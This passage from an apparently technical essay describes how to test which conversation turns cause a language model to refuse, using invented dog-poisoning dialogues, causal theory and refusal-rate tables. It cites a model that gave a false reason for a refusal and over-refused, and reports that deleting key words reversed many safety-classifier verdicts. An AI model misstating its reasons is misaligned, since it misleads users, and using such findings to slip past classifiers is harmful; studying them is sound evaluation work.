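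Mueller argues that missing a few components can matter even when there are many, because the misses may not be random. A network may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others. Non-random misses seem even more likely in conversations, because users tend to repeat what matters most to them. Removing one turn at a time is therefore most likely to miss the wish that a user kept insisting on.

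The evidence is weaker for components than for turns. Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet found a clear case of simultaneous overdetermination among the components of a large language model. Their effects usually add up, so each component makes a measurable difference. Researchers had, however, documented cases of preemption, in which other components compensate when one is disabled.

Mueller's claim that simple removal finds the preempting cause and misses the backup holds only if the backup is imperfect. Suppose turn 1 could raise the refusal rate only to 0.60 without turn 3. Removing turn 3 would then lower the rate by 0.37, and the tester would notice. In the dog example the backup is nearly perfect, so simple removal misses both turns.

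Mueller recommends disabling components in combination, and also activating them where they are normally inactive. A component would count if disabling it weakens the behaviour or activating it produces the behaviour. For turns, this would mean accepting any that pass either the removal test or the sufficiency test. That rule would identify repeated wishes, but it would also accept turns that no longer mattered by the end of the conversation.

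A tester can make a related mistake when following a chain of effects. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but the boulder didn't cause the hiker to survive. Similarly, a tester might find that a user's nationality changed the model's written reasoning and that the reasoning determined the refusal. Removing the nationality still might not have prevented the refusal, because the model might have reached it through different reasoning. To find out, the tester has to measure how removing the nationality affects the refusal itself.

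### A turn that later turns have cancelled

In another invented conversation, the user says in turn a that they want to make the neighbour's dog ill. In turn b they say that they were only angry and have made up with the neighbour. In turn c they say that the dog has started barking again and that they'll put something in its food on Friday. In the final request, they ask which foods are toxic to dogs.

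| Turns shown | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| none | 0.05 |
| {a} | 0.90 |
| {b} | 0.05 |
| {c} | 0.90 |
| {a,b} | 0.10 |
| {a,c} | 0.95 |
| {b,c} | 0.90 |
| {a,b,c} | 0.90 |

The sufficiency gap of {a} is 0.90 − 0.90 = 0, so turn a alone produces the same refusal rate as the full conversation. But the user withdrew the wish in turn b, and adding that turn to a lowers the rate from 0.90 to 0.10. In the full conversation, the refusal depends on turn c, because removing c lowers the rate by 0.80, while removing a doesn't lower it.

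The first two tests can't distinguish this case from overdetermination, because {a} and the remaining turns, {b,c}, are both sufficient. The tester can distinguish them by adding turns back. Adding b to {a} lowers the rate from 0.90 to 0.10, so {a} is not super-sufficient. With a tolerance of 0.05, {c} is super-sufficient, because every subset that contains c has a rate of 0.90 or 0.95.

A search could easily return the wrong turn. With a threshold of 0.85, backward elimination would first remove b, because that raises the rate to 0.95. Either a or c alone then gives 0.90, so the search would choose between them at random. Averaging does somewhat better, with Shapley values of 0.30 for a, −0.15 for b and 0.70 for c, but it still gives credit to a, where the user stated a wish they later took back.

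Halpern and Pearl's definition gets this right because of part (b) of its second condition. Turn a matters only when b and c are both absent. The refusal rate is then 0.05 without a and 0.90 with it, so part (a) holds. Part (b) also requires the refusal to persist when any part of that contingency is undone. With a present, restoring b but not c lowers the rate to 0.10, so part (b) fails and turn a is not a cause.

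An earlier version of the definition lacked this requirement, and Hopkins and Pearl found a counterexample with the same structure. In their example, one man loads a gun that nobody fires, and another man shoots and kills the prisoner. Under the earlier version, loading the unfired gun was a cause of the prisoner's death.

### A final request that the model refuses anyway

Suppose the final request is instead for a way to poison the neighbour's dog without a vet finding out. The refusal rates might be v(none) = 0.94, v(1) = 0.96, v(2) = 0.95 and v(N) = 0.97. With a threshold of 0.9, every subset passes, including the unrelated turn 2. Adding earlier turns raises the refusal rate by at most 0.03, which is about the standard error of that difference with 100 replies per condition.

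The remedy is to measure the baseline before looking for any subset. It also helps to report how much of the effect of context a subset recovers:

(v(S) − v(none)) / (v(N) − v(none))

In the main dog example, this ratio is 0.93/0.95, or 98%, for {1} and zero for {2}. If the denominator is no larger than its sampling error, the ratio is meaningless and the tester should stop.

High baselines are probably common for openly harmful requests. *ALTSTEER* (2026) uses an internal gate that responds to a model's refusal-related activity. The gate activated on 93.0% of harmful benchmark requests sent alone, and on 89.5% when they followed a harmless question on the same topic and the model's reply. These figures measure internal activity rather than refusals, and one harmless exchange is a very mild test. Still, the small difference suggests that most of the signal came from the requests themselves.

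Any history can also change the rate, so a second baseline with unrelated turns is useful. For its unrelated openings, the benchmark experiment in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* used other requests in the same category that the same model had already refused. A tester could use similar openings to check whether any earlier refusal would have the same effect as the turns in S.

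### Refusals that match only in number

A subset can also reach the right refusal rate without reproducing the original refusal. For example, a selector trained together with a classifier may signal the answer to it through the choice of turns. Giving those turns to the chat model itself tests for this. If the model then refuses the dog question only 2% of the time, the selected turns were signaling the answer to the classifier. Subramanian and colleagues cite work by Hsia and colleagues showing that methods can exploit shortcuts to do well on explanation benchmarks, so a high score for sufficiency or comprehensiveness doesn't replace this check.

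Shortening a conversation can also create a new reason to refuse. Suppose the user states the harmful wish in turn 1, asks whether chocolate is bad for dogs in turn 2, and changes the subject in turn 3. The final request is "how much of that would it take?"

| Turns shown | Refused as dangerous | Refused as unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3} | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| {3} | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
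| {2,3} | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Judged by total refusals, turn 3 is sufficient, with a gap of 0.02, but the gap for refusals on grounds of danger is 0.94. Restoring turn 2 gives "that" a meaning again, and the model answers almost every time. The baseline would also be high, because the request is just as unclear with no history, so a tester who counted only total refusals would blame the final request and stop testing.

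*RefusalBench* (2025), which concerns models that answer from supplied text, has separate codes for missing information, ambiguous questions, contradictory context and false premises. These codes, plus one for danger, would cover most of what can go wrong in a shortened chat. The contradiction code would fit the conversation with the novel and the exam, where leaving out one excuse removes the conflict.

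Yuan and colleagues found that removing context can increase refusals. When they ran their 20-turn scenarios without the earlier context, full compliance generally fell. Full refusals stayed about the same or fell slightly for three of the four models but rose sharply for the fourth. They suggest that this model is more willing to respond when it can see a technical context, which many of the scenarios supplied. If such a model refuses a shortened conversation, the shortening itself may have caused the refusal.

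The stated reason for a refusal is useful but not conclusive. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes an older ChatGPT conversation in which the model refused to collect data from a website, with the explanation that this was unethical and against OpenAI's policies. The paper notes that the real obstacle was the model's lack of internet access. A tester who suspects that the stated reason is wrong can supply whatever the reply lists as missing and see whether the model still refuses.

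Finally, the refusal may come from a separate classifier. Suppose a provider's filter reads the whole conversation and blocks it 96% of the time. Given only turn 1, the filter lets the request through, and the chat model refuses 95% of the time. The refusal rates nearly match, but the refusals come from different systems. Error codes or stop reasons would show which system refused.

Results for one filter may not apply to another. Subramanian and colleagues ran two safety classifiers, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, on 8,057 conversations that their source had labelled as successful attacks. Llama Guard flagged 926 and ShieldGemma flagged 1,029, with only 255 in common. Deleting the 15% of user words that the trained probe ranked highest reversed 50.6% of Llama Guard's verdicts and 28.7% of ShieldGemma's. An auditor who finds the turn that triggers one filter would have to start again if the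 provider replaced that filter.

### When reproducing the refusal is enough

A sufficient subset is still enough for many uses. The claim that turn 1 reproduces the refusal is true in both the main dog example and its preempted version. It is false only if read as a claim about what the refusal relied on. A developer who wants a short test case for a needless refusal, or a user who wants to report one without sharing the whole chat, needs only a subset that reproduces it.

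The causal theories also give sufficiency some support. Under the NESS test from legal theory, something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. Every turn in a minimal sufficient subset seems to meet that standard, if "sufficient" means sufficient given everything else that was true. That requirement excludes the withdrawn wish in turn a. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives conditions under which a definition based on this test agrees with Halpern and Pearl's, and those conditions hold in all the examples Halpern and Pearl considered.

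Halpern and Pearl also distinguish causes from explanations. When either match would have burned the forest, they consider one match a reasonable explanation of the fire, even though both were causes. When the fire needed both matches, one match alone would not satisfy an investigator. On this account, {1} explains the refusal in the repeated-wish conversation, but neither turn alone explains the refusal in the conversation about the gap in the fence.

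Finding a sufficient subset is most useful for shortening a conversation history without changing the model's behaviour. If software keeps turn 1 and drops turns 2 and 3, the refusal rate falls only from 0.97 to 0.95. The engineer doesn't need to know whether turn 3 was redundant or had preempted turn 1.

But the engineer also needs the shortened history to work for later requests. In the conversation with the withdrawn wish, keeping only turn a preserves the current refusal. If the user then abandons the new plan as well, a model with the full history may start answering again, while a model with only turn a may still react to the old wish. The engineer should therefore compare the two histories on a range of likely next messages.

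Preserving the facts doesn't guarantee the same behaviour either. *DailySafe* replaced the images in its conversations with written descriptions, and the share of conversations handled safely rose for 14 of the 16 models, by up to 30.6 points. Removing the images without describing them lowered that share for all 16. The benchmark measures safe handling of risks rather than refusals, but software that turns images into text to save space could change refusals in the same way. The engineer has to run the model to find out, as a sufficiency test does.

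### An order for the tests

For a claim about reliance, the order of the tests matters because some results make later ones meaningless.

1. Separate blocks by filters from refusals that the chat model wrote, and sort the written refusals by reason. Use only refusals of the original kind in every later step.
2. Measure v(N) and v(none), and the rate after unrelated turns. If the baseline is close to v(N), stop.
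3. Give S and the final request to the chat model, with fresh replies if a search or selector chose S.
4. Remove S and measure the rate for the remaining turns.
5. Add the other turns back to S, one at a time and in a few random groups.
6. If the remaining turns are sufficient, look for another sufficient subset among them and remove both.
7. If two subsets are each sufficient and the weights are available, hold one subset's internal contribution at its original value while replacing the other.

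In the table, "high" means close to v(N) and "low" means close to the baseline. All rows except the first assume a low baseline.

| S alone | Turns outside S | S with others added back | What the tester can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Any | Any | If the baseline is high: the final request is enough, and the tests don't show that any earlier turn matters |
| High | Low | Stays high | The refusal depends on S, and S produces it without help |
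| High | Low | Drops for some additions | The refusal depends on S, but also on how the other turns offset one another |
| High | High | Stays high | S is one of at least two sufficient subsets, and only step 7 can show whether the model used it |
| High | High | Drops for some additions | Other turns can cancel S, so the refusal may depend on turns outside it |
| Low | Low | High for some additions | The refusal needs S together with other turns |
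| Low | High | Any | Neither test shows that the refusal depends on S |

In the main dog example, {1} belongs in the fourth row and {1,3} in the second. In the example with contradictory excuses, {1} belongs in the third row, and in the one with the withdrawn wish, {a} belongs in the fifth. Each turn about the gap in the fence belongs in the sixth. Intermediate rates don't fit neatly into any row, and the tester should report them as partial effects.

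If S is a single turn in a 20-turn conversation, measuring v(N), v(none), v(S) and the rate without S takes 400 calls at 100 replies each. Adding the other 19 turns back one at a time takes another 1,900. The total of 2,300 is about a ninth of the maximum for backward elimination, so an auditor who can run the search can usually check its result too.

The last row doesn't prove that S is irrelevant. Suppose a user gives three hints, and any two are enough to produce a refusal. The refusal rate is 0.02 with no hints, 0.10 with one, 0.90 with two and 0.95 with all three. Adding one hint to none raises the rate only to 0.10, and removing one from all three lowers it only to 0.90. But if one hint is already missing, removing another lowers the rate from 0.90 to 0.10. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, every hint is a cause, and each has a Shapley value of 0.31. Before ruling out a turn, the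 tester should therefore also try removing it from some partial histories.
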